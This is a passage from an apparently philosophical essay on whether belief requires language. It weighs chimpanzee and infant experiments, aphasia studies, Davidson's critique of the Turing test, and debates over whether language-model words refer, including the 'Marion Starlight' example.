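They did have to keep track of the rattle, but it is less clear that they had to think about it as evidence. Suppose that a chimpanzee starts out treating the two boxes as equally likely to hold the apple. Suppose also that a shaken box rattles nine times in ten if it holds apple and one time in ten if it doesn't. After a rattle, the probability that the apple is in that box is

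0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now the experimenter takes out a stone. A box with a stone in it would have rattled with or without apple, so the rattle is no longer evidence of apple, and the probability falls back to 0.5. Even a weak clue about the other box, such as a trail of peanuts leading to it, should then make the animal switch. If the experimenter takes out a leaf instead, the probability stays at 0.9, because a leaf doesn't rattle.

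These numbers are invented, but the calculation gives the right answer for both the stone and the leaf, and it involves only boxes, noises and stones. An animal that worked roughly like this would need to know what makes boxes rattle, but would never need to consider its own beliefs. Engelmann told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that the behavior is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection, but this calculation may explain it without any.

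Either explanation casts doubt on one of Davidson's premises about the concept of belief. If the chimpanzees were judging their reasons to be bad, then animals without language have at least a simple grasp of error. If they were only working out what had made the noise, they still took the apple to be in one box, held to this when they saw a leaf, and gave it up when they saw a stone. That looks very much like having a belief and revising it, and it did not require the concept of belief.

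He could still insist that the animals were only responding to one stimulus after another. This is harder to say about the chimpanzees than about the dog that goes on to the next tree. The chimpanzees' response to the stone depended on what they had heard earlier and on what stones can do, and the same pattern appeared with pictures behind glass. When a response depends on enough of what an animal has learned, calling it "only a response" amounts to calling it a belief.

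Some evidence also suggests that chimpanzees act as if they might be wrong before anyone corrects them. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which held food. They then offered the animal a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was in its cup. The chimpanzees took the safe reward more often when they had not seen where the food went, and when there were more places it could be. A person who behaved like this would probably be thinking "I may have got this wrong," but a chimpanzee might only have a weaker expectation of food, which doesn't require thinking about its own mistakes.

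Responding well to undermined evidence, as in the stone test, is good evidence of belief, but it shouldn't be a requirement, because many believers do it badly. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs all responded unselectively to unreliability. Few people will conclude from this that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

### From a choice to a belief

We can't ask a chimpanzee where it thinks the apple is, so the experimenters have to infer this from what it does. They can do this because of four things they arrange or know in advance.

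The experimenters know what the animal wants. Chimpanzees like apple, and a chimpanzee that reaches for a box in this setting is almost certainly trying to get some. Without this assumption, the experimenters could infer very little about its beliefs from its choice, and nobody can make a similar assumption as safely about a language model.

The experimenters also control what the animal has seen and heard, so they can mislead it. This is useful because an animal with a true belief will often act the same way as one that simply detects the food. A chimpanzee that goes to a box of apple might be following its nose, but smell cannot explain why it chooses a box because of a misleading picture of an apple. For the same reason, Malcolm's dog is a better example when it barks at the wrong tree than at the right one.

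Next, the experimenters set up the choice so that different beliefs lead to different actions. If an animal thinks the apple is on the left, it should go left, and if a stone has just removed its reason for thinking so, it should be more willing to go right. If it would do the same thing in both cases, we could not tell from the experiment which belief it had.

Finally, they have to exclude other explanations. If the chimpanzees had always followed the most recent clue, they would have switched every time a weak clue followed a strong one, and mostly they didn't. According to SciTechDaily, the team also used computer models of the animals' choices to rule out this recency bias and the possibility that the animals just followed the most obvious cue. The leaf rules out the idea that any interference with the box would be enough.

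None of this proves that the chimpanzee has a belief, since someone could deny it without contradiction. But people often make the same kind of inference about each other. If a man who wants to catch a train runs to platform 4 because the board has wrongly listed it there, we know without asking him that he believes the train leaves from that platform.

The chimpanzee also fits Stalnaker's definition well, although it has no language. On this evidence, belief doesn't require language, though language would make the chimpanzee's belief much easier to discover. The experiment can't show whether belief requires action, because every animal in these studies can act.

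### Watching someone else make a mistake

Other researchers study whether animals and infants understand that *others* have false beliefs. This work is relevant to Davidson's argument because he thought that no creature without language could have the concept of belief. It is much less relevant to whether animals and infants have beliefs themselves.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed short films to 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in a gorilla suit hits a man on the back and hides in one of two haystacks. The gorilla then moves to the other haystack and later leaves the scene. The man is always away when the gorilla leaves, and in some versions he is also away when it moves between haystacks. When he returns, he walks toward the middle, giving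 no sign of which haystack he will search.

Most of the apes looked first at the haystack where the man would wrongly expect the gorilla to be. The gorilla was no longer hiding in either haystack, so they could not have been looking at its real location. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that about a quarter of the apes looked at neither haystack, which left 29 for the main analysis. He also describes a simpler explanation, that the apes might have learned that others search for things where they last saw them. They could use this rule without any idea of what the man was thinking.

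The test came from research on human infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place. The toy then moved, in some cases without her knowing. In those cases, the infants looked longer when she reached for the toy's new location than when she reached for the place where she had left it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the long argument that followed. If a longer look means surprise, infants expect people to act on false beliefs more than two years before they can pass the usual spoken tests. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that two-year-olds also looked ahead to where a mistaken person would search.

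These results have not replicated well. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the looking-time studies with 18-month-olds and could not reproduce the effect. The infants they tested seemed to have no clear expectation about what a mistaken person would do. The researchers suggest that infants may track whether someone knows something without representing the person's false belief. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to replicate Southgate's result, first with 48 children and then with 78.

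The most damaging replication attempt is probably *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), because two of the original researchers took part. The team tested 160 children with the original films. Only about half looked at the right place even when predicting the person's action did not require attributing a false belief. A test that can't get children to predict an ordinary action is not much use for finding out what they expect a mistaken person to do.

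### ManyBabies 2

A large group of laboratories then started again with a simpler test, of whether toddlers distinguish a person who knows something from a person who doesn't, before going on to false belief. Their project, ManyBabies 2, includes researchers who had reported the original effects and researchers who had failed to find them. Lucie Zimmer, who helped run the study, includes the full report in her doctoral thesis.

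The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y. The mouse comes out of one arm and hides in a box. When the bear follows, viewers who expect it to go after the mouse should look at the exit nearest that box before the bear appears. The toddlers did this in the warm-up films. In the last one, about 60 percent of their first looks went to the correct exit, compared with about three quarters for 703 adults.

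In the test films, the mouse moved from one box to the other. The bear either saw all of this or was away and could not know where the mouse was. Of the time they spent looking at the two exits, adults spent about 58 percent on the one near the mouse when the bear knew the mouse's location and about 38 percent when it didn't. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56 percent when the bear knew and about 66 percent when it didn't.

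Nobody had predicted this result. The toddlers may not distinguish knowledge from ignorance, although studies in which children interact with people suggest that they do at this age. The films may also have been too demanding, or differences in timing between them may have affected where the toddlers looked. The method worked with adults, so a general flaw in it is a less likely explanation. For now, the result makes the infant studies poor evidence that the concept of belief comes before language. It doesn't show that infants fail to understand false belief, because the study did not test that.

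This helps Davidson less than one might expect. Even if no infant understands false belief, the toddlers in the study still watched the exit near the mouse. The simplest explanation is that they correctly thought the mouse was there. Their failure would count against their having beliefs only if a believer must have the concept of belief. Davidson holds that premise, but the failure doesn't support it.

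### How much a look can show

Looking is a minimal form of action. When a chimpanzee reaches for a box, it gives up the other box, and we know what it hopes to gain. An infant who stares at a puppet for an extra four seconds gives up little and may not be trying to achieve anything. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say that the tasks rarely show whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Testing more babies gives a more precise estimate of how long they look but does not show why.

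Looking ahead is somewhat better evidence than looking longer, because the infant has to look at a place before anything happens there. It is still less informative than the chimpanzee's choice, because we know the chimpanzee's goal but not the infant's. Infants may want to see where the bear comes out, or they may just be looking at where the mouse was on the screen.

Some tests use fuller actions. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) let apes help a person who was trying to open a box. If he wrongly believed that his toy was still inside, opening the other box, where the toy was, would help him. If he knew that the toy had moved, he presumably wanted something else from the box he was trying to open. The apes as a group responded differently in the two cases. The result depends on apes wanting to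 help, which is a less secure assumption than that they want apple.

### Learned rules

Bugnyar's rule about where people search illustrates a general objection. For almost any experiment that seems to show an animal thinking about minds, someone can find a rule about visible behavior that would produce the same result. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the rule that a person will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body faces it. A dog that follows this rule can behave as though it knows what people see.

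Better experiments can exclude particular rules. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had seen food go into one bucket, but only one of them had seen food go into another. When the rival chose first, out of sight, the better-informed chimpanzee avoided the bucket they both knew about, which the rival had probably emptied. When she chose first, she had no such reason to avoid it. This excludes the rule "avoid any food that a rival has looked at," because the rival had looked at the same food in both cases.

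A more general method is to test the animal in a situation for which it has no rule. Researchers can let it discover whether it can see through an unfamiliar barrier, then watch what it expects of a person behind the same kind of barrier. Because it has never seen anyone behave in this situation, it has to draw on its own experience. The dogs did not draw on theirs, but members of Krupenye's team later reported that apes do in a version of the false-belief test.

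We can always propose a more complicated rule, but eventually the rule is no simpler than the belief. If the chimpanzees in the box experiment followed a learned rule, it would have to be something like "choose the box that rattled, unless someone takes out an object that could have made the noise." To apply this rule, an animal has to know which objects make noises and remember that the box rattled. The rule also does not cover the picture behind the glass, where the chimpanzees did the same thing.

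Even where a behavior rule is the right explanation, the ape usually still has a belief, though it is about the man's behavior rather than his mind. An ape that has learned that others search where they last saw things may not have the concept of belief. But it takes this rule to be true, uses it to predict what a particular man will do, and could be mistaken.

### What exactly does the chimpanzee believe?

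The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a different difficulty in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). A dog digs where it buried a bone, and we say it believes a bone is there. But the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and it may not distinguish them from convincing plastic ones. It lacks so much of what people know about bones that "bone" doesn't seem the right word for what it believes is there, and no other English word fits better. Stich thought that the dog's inner states work much as ours do, but that we can't say what their content is. Whether they are beliefs then depends on whether a belief can have content that nobody can state, and he didn't think our ordinary idea of belief settles that question.

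This difficulty is related to Davidson's question about the oldest tree in sight, but it is worse in one way. We can't say a chimpanzee believes of a certain box that it contains apple unless the chimpanzee has some way of thinking about apple. Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part in the box experiment, told Scientific American that he is agnostic about the content of the animals' reflection. They might think mainly in pictures, for example. A picture of an apple in a box does not settle whether the thought is "there is apple in there," "there is food in there" or "there is something round and red in there."

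Experiments can narrow this down, though. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that would normally eat lettuce looked around for the missing banana and often left the lettuce alone, so they had expected something more specific than food. Experimenters could also swap a ripe banana for an unripe one, or a real one for a plastic one, and learn a little more each time. They would probably never find an English sentence that fits exactly, but they might still learn what the monkey takes to be the case, in the sense of which changes would surprise it.

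José Luis Bermúdez assigns content in roughly this way too in *Thinking Without Words* (2003). Like Stalnaker, he looks at what would make an animal's action succeed, given what it wants. The content of the belief is then as specific as the conditions for success. If any fruit would have satisfied the animal, "fruit" describes its belief better than "apple."

Bermúdez thinks that animals, like people, can learn that food is not in one cup and infer that it must be in the other. A person may use the word "not" to make this inference, but an animal could use pairs of opposites such as present and absent, which it can represent without a general idea of negation. In a further part of their experiments, Jones and Call showed chimpanzees what was in the cup they had not chosen, and the chimpanzees changed their choices accordingly. Jones and Call conclude that this kind of inference does not require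 language.

Bermúdez accepts Davidson's claim that the concept of belief requires language, but rejects his claim that having beliefs requires that concept. He argues that to think about a thought, one must be able to hold it in mind as an object, and that only sentences of a public language make this possible. On his account, a chimpanzee can believe that there is apple in the box but can't consider whether that belief is true or well supported. If Engelmann is right that the chimpanzees reflected on their evidence, Bermúdez is wrong that such reflection requires language. If they only worked out what had made the noise, his account fits them well.

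### Adults who have lost their language

Some people with severe aphasia, usually caused by a stroke or another injury to the left side of the brain, can no longer produce or understand sentences. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with very little grammar left, who could use and understand some single words but not put them together. He could still work out the likely causes of events and put pictures of a story in order. He also passed tests that required him to recognize someone else's false belief, with questions that used as few words as possible. Varley and colleagues later found patients who could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, but couldn't use word order to tell who did what to whom in a sentence.

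Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combine such cases with brain imaging in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). In healthy adults, the brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logical problems or think about what someone else has in mind. If people reasoned by silently talking to themselves, these areas should be active. Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude that most of the kinds of thought researchers have tested do not require language.

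But the patients had all learned a language as children. Davidson could say that they acquired the concept of belief through conversation and kept it when they lost the ability to converse. Their cases show that a person can go on having beliefs and reasoning with them after losing most language, but not that anyone could begin to have beliefs without it. Evidence for that has to come from chimpanzees and other animals that never had a language, and from infants who have not yet learned one. The patients are better evidence against the idea that a belief is a sentence one is ready to say. A man who can no longer put together the sentence "she thinks the keys are in the drawer" can still recognize that she thinks this, and point to where she will look.

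Fedorenko and her colleagues argue that the separation also works in reverse, since some people with brain damage have trouble reasoning and solving problems although their language seems intact. They can speak fluently and grammatically about a problem they cannot solve, so even in humans fluent speech is an unreliable guide to the thinking behind it.

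## The text-only language model: speech without contact with the world

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell from the answers which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would fool an average interrogator at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute interview. Language models are now very good at fooling interrogators. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to tell a person from a chatbot, and Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* describes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as strikingly successful at fooling them.

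Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, thought the prediction was probably right, but he doubted that winning the game would show that the computer was thinking. Although he is the best-known defender of the view that belief requires language, and the game tests only language, he thought that typed answers could not show whether the machine meant anything by its words.

### What the interrogator cannot see

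Davidson first simplified Turing's imitation game because he saw two problems with it. A pebble wired to a terminal would get some score, because an interrogator might mistake its silence for that of an uncooperative person. A machine might also think well and still be easy to tell from a human. Davidson therefore removed the human competitor and had the interrogator question a single object and decide whether it was thinking.

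Normally we can tell that someone thinks without knowing any of her particular thoughts, just by seeing that she is human. The interrogator at the terminal can't see the object he is questioning, so he has to discover some particular thought it has, and to do that he has to find out what its words mean.

Suppose the interrogator asks about dogs and the object replies that they bark. Davidson accepted that somebody's thinking must be responsible, because the reply is grammatical and fits the question, and it would be too much to suppose that this happened by accident. But the thinking may not be the object's. Perhaps a programmer who knew about dogs connected the word "dog" to other words and gave the object only those connections. In that case the programmer supplied the meaning, so the interrogator is right to read the answer as a remark about dogs, even though the object means nothing by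 it.

To rule this out, the interrogator needs to know how the object's words are connected with things. With a person, we can assume that she learned English in the usual way, surrounded by dogs and by people calling them dogs, or we can watch what she says as dogs come and go. The game hides both kinds of evidence. Davidson objected that Turing let the interrogator see too little of the object's outward behavior, whereas critics often object that Turing looked only at behavior. Davidson wanted the interrogator to see the object and watch how its answers depended on events that both of them could observe.

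So far this is mostly an evidential claim. A person at the other end of the line means something by her words even if the interrogator can't establish that she does, and the same might be true of a machine. But Davidson also made a constitutive claim when he wrote that to have a semantics an object must "operate in the world in a certain way."

### Cogs

Suppose engineers give the object a camera, and it types "That's a dog" whenever someone asks and a dog is in view. Its words now match the world about as well as an English speaker's do. Davidson still wasn't satisfied, and he explained why with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A man has never seen or heard of a dog. He knows only cogs, which look exactly like dogs but aren't, and he calls them "dogs." When he first meets a real dog, he says "That's a dog," as anyone would. Davidson thought the man was mistaken, because his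 word applies to cogs. The man's present dispositions are the same as ours, and he differs from us only in having encountered cogs and no dogs in the past.

The machine with the camera is worse off, because its past contains neither. Somebody who knew about dogs helped to build it, but Davidson doubted that this was enough for the machine to mean anything by the sentence. "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort," he wrote. On this view, history is part of what gives a word its meaning, so no amount of watching the man today could make his word mean dog. The requirement also makes it harder to tell whether a machine means anything. We can infer most people's histories from the fact that they are people, but we can learn a machine's history only by being told about it or by watching the machine long enough to see some of it.

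In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation," Davidson asked what else a thinking machine would need. He thought it could be made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice, and it wouldn't matter that people had built it. But it would have to have learned from causal contact with things, because any thought about squid or sawdust must somehow trace back to samples of them. He accepted the strange consequence that if lightning struck a rotten log and by chance produced an exact copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts, even though it would seem to recognize his friends and would answer questions in what sounded like English. But the copy could also walk to Davidson's house and try his key in the door, and a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that it believed the key would fit.

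Neither essay requires much action. The man in the example only needs to have seen cogs, and the object in the open could satisfy the interrogator by saying the right things as dogs come and go. Davidson wanted a thinking machine to resemble a person physically in important ways, but mainly so that people could interpret it. He chiefly required contact with the world, and most of that contact could consist of the world affecting the thinker.

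### GPT-3 at the terminal

GPT-3 had no programmer of the kind Davidson imagined, since nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule connecting "dog" with "bark." Its parameters came from training on text by a vast number of people, many of whom had encountered dogs. But Davidson's suspicion still applies if we put these writers in the programmer's place. They knew what they were talking about, and the model may have learned only how their words go together.

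The model comes closer to meeting Davidson's demand for a network of beliefs. Davidson pointed out that a computer can tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays without knowing it, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. The computers he knew had the timetable and little else. GPT-3 could write at length about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. If these are just more words, they don't help it meet the demand, but the model at least doesn't fail for lack of breadth.

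The game also hides much less about GPT-3. It conceals most of what a person at the other terminal can do, but a text-only model can only produce text, and looking behind the terminal would reveal a room full of computers. We also know roughly what GPT-3's history was, because its developers have told us that it consisted of text. So we can't say that its words may be connected with dogs in some way the interrogator can't observe. They are connected with dogs only if the connections that run through other people's writing are enough.

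Davidson left a little room for such connections. He thought it was unclear exactly what history a creature needs in order to think, and he wrote that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with. So he counted exchanging letters as a way of being in touch with someone.

The model and the interrogator also share one part of the world, the conversation itself. If the interrogator types "you used the word 'kettle' twice in your last answer," both have access to the two uses, and he can check whether the reply fits. On Davidson's account of triangulation, a child's word "cow" refers to the nearest shared cause of her responses and her teacher's. For a chatbot and its user, that cause is usually text. By Davidson's standards, then, a text-only model would be better placed to have thoughts about words than about dogs.

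Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that nobody can think about Socrates without the right causal link to him, but argues against Davidson that this doesn't show that a machine without such links can't think at all. A brain kept alive in a vat could still dream that a four-legged creature was moving about, understand what legs do for a creature, and be as good at mathematics as the same brain in a body.

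Kuczynski is convincing about mathematics. Nobody has causal contact with the number seven, so a lack of causal contact can't be what stops a model from believing that seven is prime. His other examples apply less well to language models. We feel sure that the brain in the vat is thinking because we imagine it having dreams, and we can't assume that GPT-3 has anything like a dream. Kuczynski also leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. But if he is right, a lack of causal contact counts against beliefs about particular subjects, and might rule out beliefs about dogs but not beliefs about prime numbers.

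### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known version of this worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Bender and Koller argue that a model that learns by predicting text can't learn to do this, because the text contains expressions but not what people intended by them.

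In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will respond to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar-sounding messages. But when A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same problem.

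The octopus story turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Within a few years, chatbots trained only on text could give sensible advice about bears and suggest improvements to a catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies. But models don't need to memorize replies, because they can combine what they have learned from millions of writers, including people who knew about bears, to form new ones.

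The claim about meaning could still be true, since an octopus that was never detected might only be matching forms extremely well. But then the story would contain no conversational failure to use as evidence, and the case against the octopus would rest on its lack of contact with coconuts. As Bender and Koller note, it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

This worry is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called it the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate the problem for systems that work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. These lists are less arbitrary than dictionary entries, because training puts words that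 people use in similar contexts close together. But the closeness of "dog" to "puppy" is still a relation between words. They argue that the model needs referential grounding, a connection between its states and the things those states are about. They distinguish this from sensorimotor grounding, which comes from perceiving and moving, and argue that a system can have referential grounding without a body.

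### Borrowing a word

Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, just as the octopus couldn't identify objects put in front of it, yet when they say "beech" they mean beeches. Putnam used this example to argue that a word can refer to something because of how other people use it, even when the speaker knows almost nothing about the thing. This view is a kind of semantic externalism, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies it to language models.

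They imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." At the same moment, a logic student named Luke sends the sentence as a text message. Luke has read only one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is really true of Gödel. But when Luke writes "Peano," he refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself.

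A model trained on the same article also got the word from those people. The objection that models see only form therefore overlooks the history of those forms. Mandelkern and Linzen think the real question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word. They think it is closer to Luke than to the ants, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply that a speaker has to intend to use a borrowed word as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. They allow that this intention can be implicit, as it is in young children, but argue that a language model can't have even an implicit one. For example, they claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same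 way whether the text is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which one it means.

This is true only of the list of numbers a model first assigns to a word. Later layers adjust those numbers to the context, as when "bank" follows "river." Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so a language model has no way of knowing that it is dealing with language. But nerve cells carry much the same kind of pulse from the eye and the ear, and people can still tell seeing from hearing.

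These arguments that models cannot have the required intention are easier to dismiss than the requirement itself. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner note that Putnam thought speakers must intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else. If he was right, we would have to show that GPT-3 had such an intention before we could use borrowed reference to explain what its states are about. An intention is an attitude much like belief, so if we simply assumed that GPT-3 had one, we would be assuming much of what is in dispute.

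Even if models don't need the intention, borrowed reference doesn't give them beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself does. A photocopy of a page about Peano contains words that refer to Peano, but no one thinks the photocopier has beliefs about him. Inheriting words from a community could explain how a model's output has content, but it leaves open whether the model takes anything to be true.

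Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models are better connected to the world than inheritance alone would make them. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and a rater who knows that Peano didn't prove the theorem may mark down a reply that claims he did. Training then favors internal states that help the model say true things, much as evolution favored hearts that pump blood. This gives those states the function of tracking the world. On this account, the original GPT-3, which had no such training, would be less connected to the world than later chatbots.

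Training on human ratings also brings a model a little closer to the history Davidson wanted, in which a person who can see the world corrects what a learner says. But a child learning the word "cow" and her teacher are both looking at the cow, whereas a model has no access to what the rater knows. Raters can also reward only what they believe to be true, so the training partly favors whatever convinces them.

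### Working back from text to its causes

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's states about cats are causally connected to cats, because they come from text that exists partly because of cats. This causal chain is longer than the one from a cat to a person's retina. They add that a representation doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. For example, a barometer reading indicates a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both.

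Long causal chains are common, however, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that not every effect represents its cause. They think that if language models have beliefs at all, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to follow which, since training rewards only token prediction.

Goldstein and Levinstein have a better reply, which is that knowing what produced a text helps to predict it. Many models will complete "It was ten below all night, and by morning the pond had" with "frozen," but a model that tracked how water behaves would get this right in a much wider range of sentences than one that had only memorized which words go with "pond." A clever enough octopus could work out from the messages what the islands must be like, as scientists work out what microscopic things must be like from what they can observe. Experiments on the internal workings of small models suggest that some of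 them do track hidden processes behind their training data.

We can come to have beliefs about something unseen by inferring it. Astronomers believed there was a planet beyond Uranus before anyone had identified Neptune through a telescope, because something was disturbing Uranus's orbit. But they already knew what planets were from having seen others. The octopus has never seen anything on land, so it has to build every idea of the islands from patterns in the messages. It could learn from these patterns that coconuts relate to palm trees roughly as eggs relate to hens, but not that the things related in this way are coconuts and palm trees rather than something else arranged in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure in general has this limit and suggest combining structure with other conditions.

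History is an obvious candidate for settling what the model's thoughts are about. The structure would supply what the model thinks, and the causal chain through the writers would make it a thought about coconuts rather than the other things that fit that structure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye challenge this combination by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with exactly the same numbers inside as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

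But a similar argument would count against people. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical compound. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a speaker there could have been in the same internal state as a speaker on Earth, yet her word "water" referred to a different liquid. If people in the same internal state can mean different things by their words, then sameness of internal state can't by itself show that a model's words mean nothing.

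### Marion Starlight

If a model only inherits its words from people, it shouldn't be able to refer to anything with a word that nobody has used for that thing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general claim that, however human language connects to the world, models can only subtract from that connection by making things up. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe cases where a model seems to add something.

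They first defend the view that a model is more like a library. A copier's output has what they call derivative meaning, which it gets from an original that somebody wrote and meant. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. Suppose a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its files to produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The result is false, but it makes sense because the program copied the name and kept the sentence's structure. They argue that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Models trained on sensible text produce sensible text, and models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

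They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and write a description using the new name. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but the task involved only text. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight," who wrote a pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, grew paranoid, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had called him that before.

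Perhaps the name still gets its reference from the model's developers, its user or its readers, though each proposal faces an objection. The developers may have intended the model's words to have meaning in general, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to represent a temperature. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a team that only wanted to measure how probable sentences are could have built the same model. The user's request might supply the intention instead, but they think the name would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the request. They find the appeal to readers more promising, since readers take the name to refer to someone. But readers could also do this with words that the wind had formed in the sand, and those words refer to nobody.

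The name might also be short for the description around it, whose words all have inherited meanings. But the line about the pamphlet sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, so if the name meant whoever did all of these things, it might well refer to no one. We seem to need something about the model that favors Robespierre before we can say that the name refers to him despite one doubtful detail. We could look for it by rerunning the conversation many times from the end of the description and asking who Marion Starlight was. If the answer were nearly always Robespierre, that would support the idea that the model had him in mind. Answers spread over several revolutionaries would suggest instead that the model had never settled on anyone.

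Lederman and Mahowald say the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald say anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, but they don't argue that interpretationism is true.

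Davidson, though an interpretationist, would also have wanted the model to respond to something he could see too. Another of their examples comes close to this: they propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and use those names to describe it. They expected models to manage this but had not tested it systematically. If the model calls a slanting row of dashes "the Bromley ridge," the interrogator can ask what lies to the left of the ridge and look for himself. He can then change a character and see whether the answer changes as it should. The model would be using its own word for something in front of them both, and its history contains plenty of dashes. By Davidson's standards, this would be much better evidence than anything the model could type about dogs, though only for beliefs about a few rows of characters.

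## Inside a text-only model: representation without clear goals or actions

Even if some of GPT-3's internal states are about dogs, they might not be beliefs, because a hope, a guess or a daydream can also be about dogs. Researchers can look for the attitude of belief more directly in a language model than in an animal, because they can record every activation (a number the model computes while it processes a text), change any of them, and see how the output changes.

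### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that sensible answers are not enough to make a system a thinker. How it arrives at them also matters, which is a reason to look inside. His example, now a standard one, is a machine with a table of every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When the judge in a Turing test types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that has gone the same way so far and prints the next line. It never works anything out, and the good sense in its answers comes from the people who filled in the table.

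Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one was intelligent. He still thought that intelligent beings could work differently from people. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours if they wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed.

Smith and colleagues mention a version of the machine closer to current models, a table that stores a real language model's replies to a huge number of inputs. If the model believed that penguins can't fly, the table would give the same answers about penguins, but few people would say that the table believed it. Interpretationists have to either accept that the table has this belief or add a condition about how the behavior is produced.

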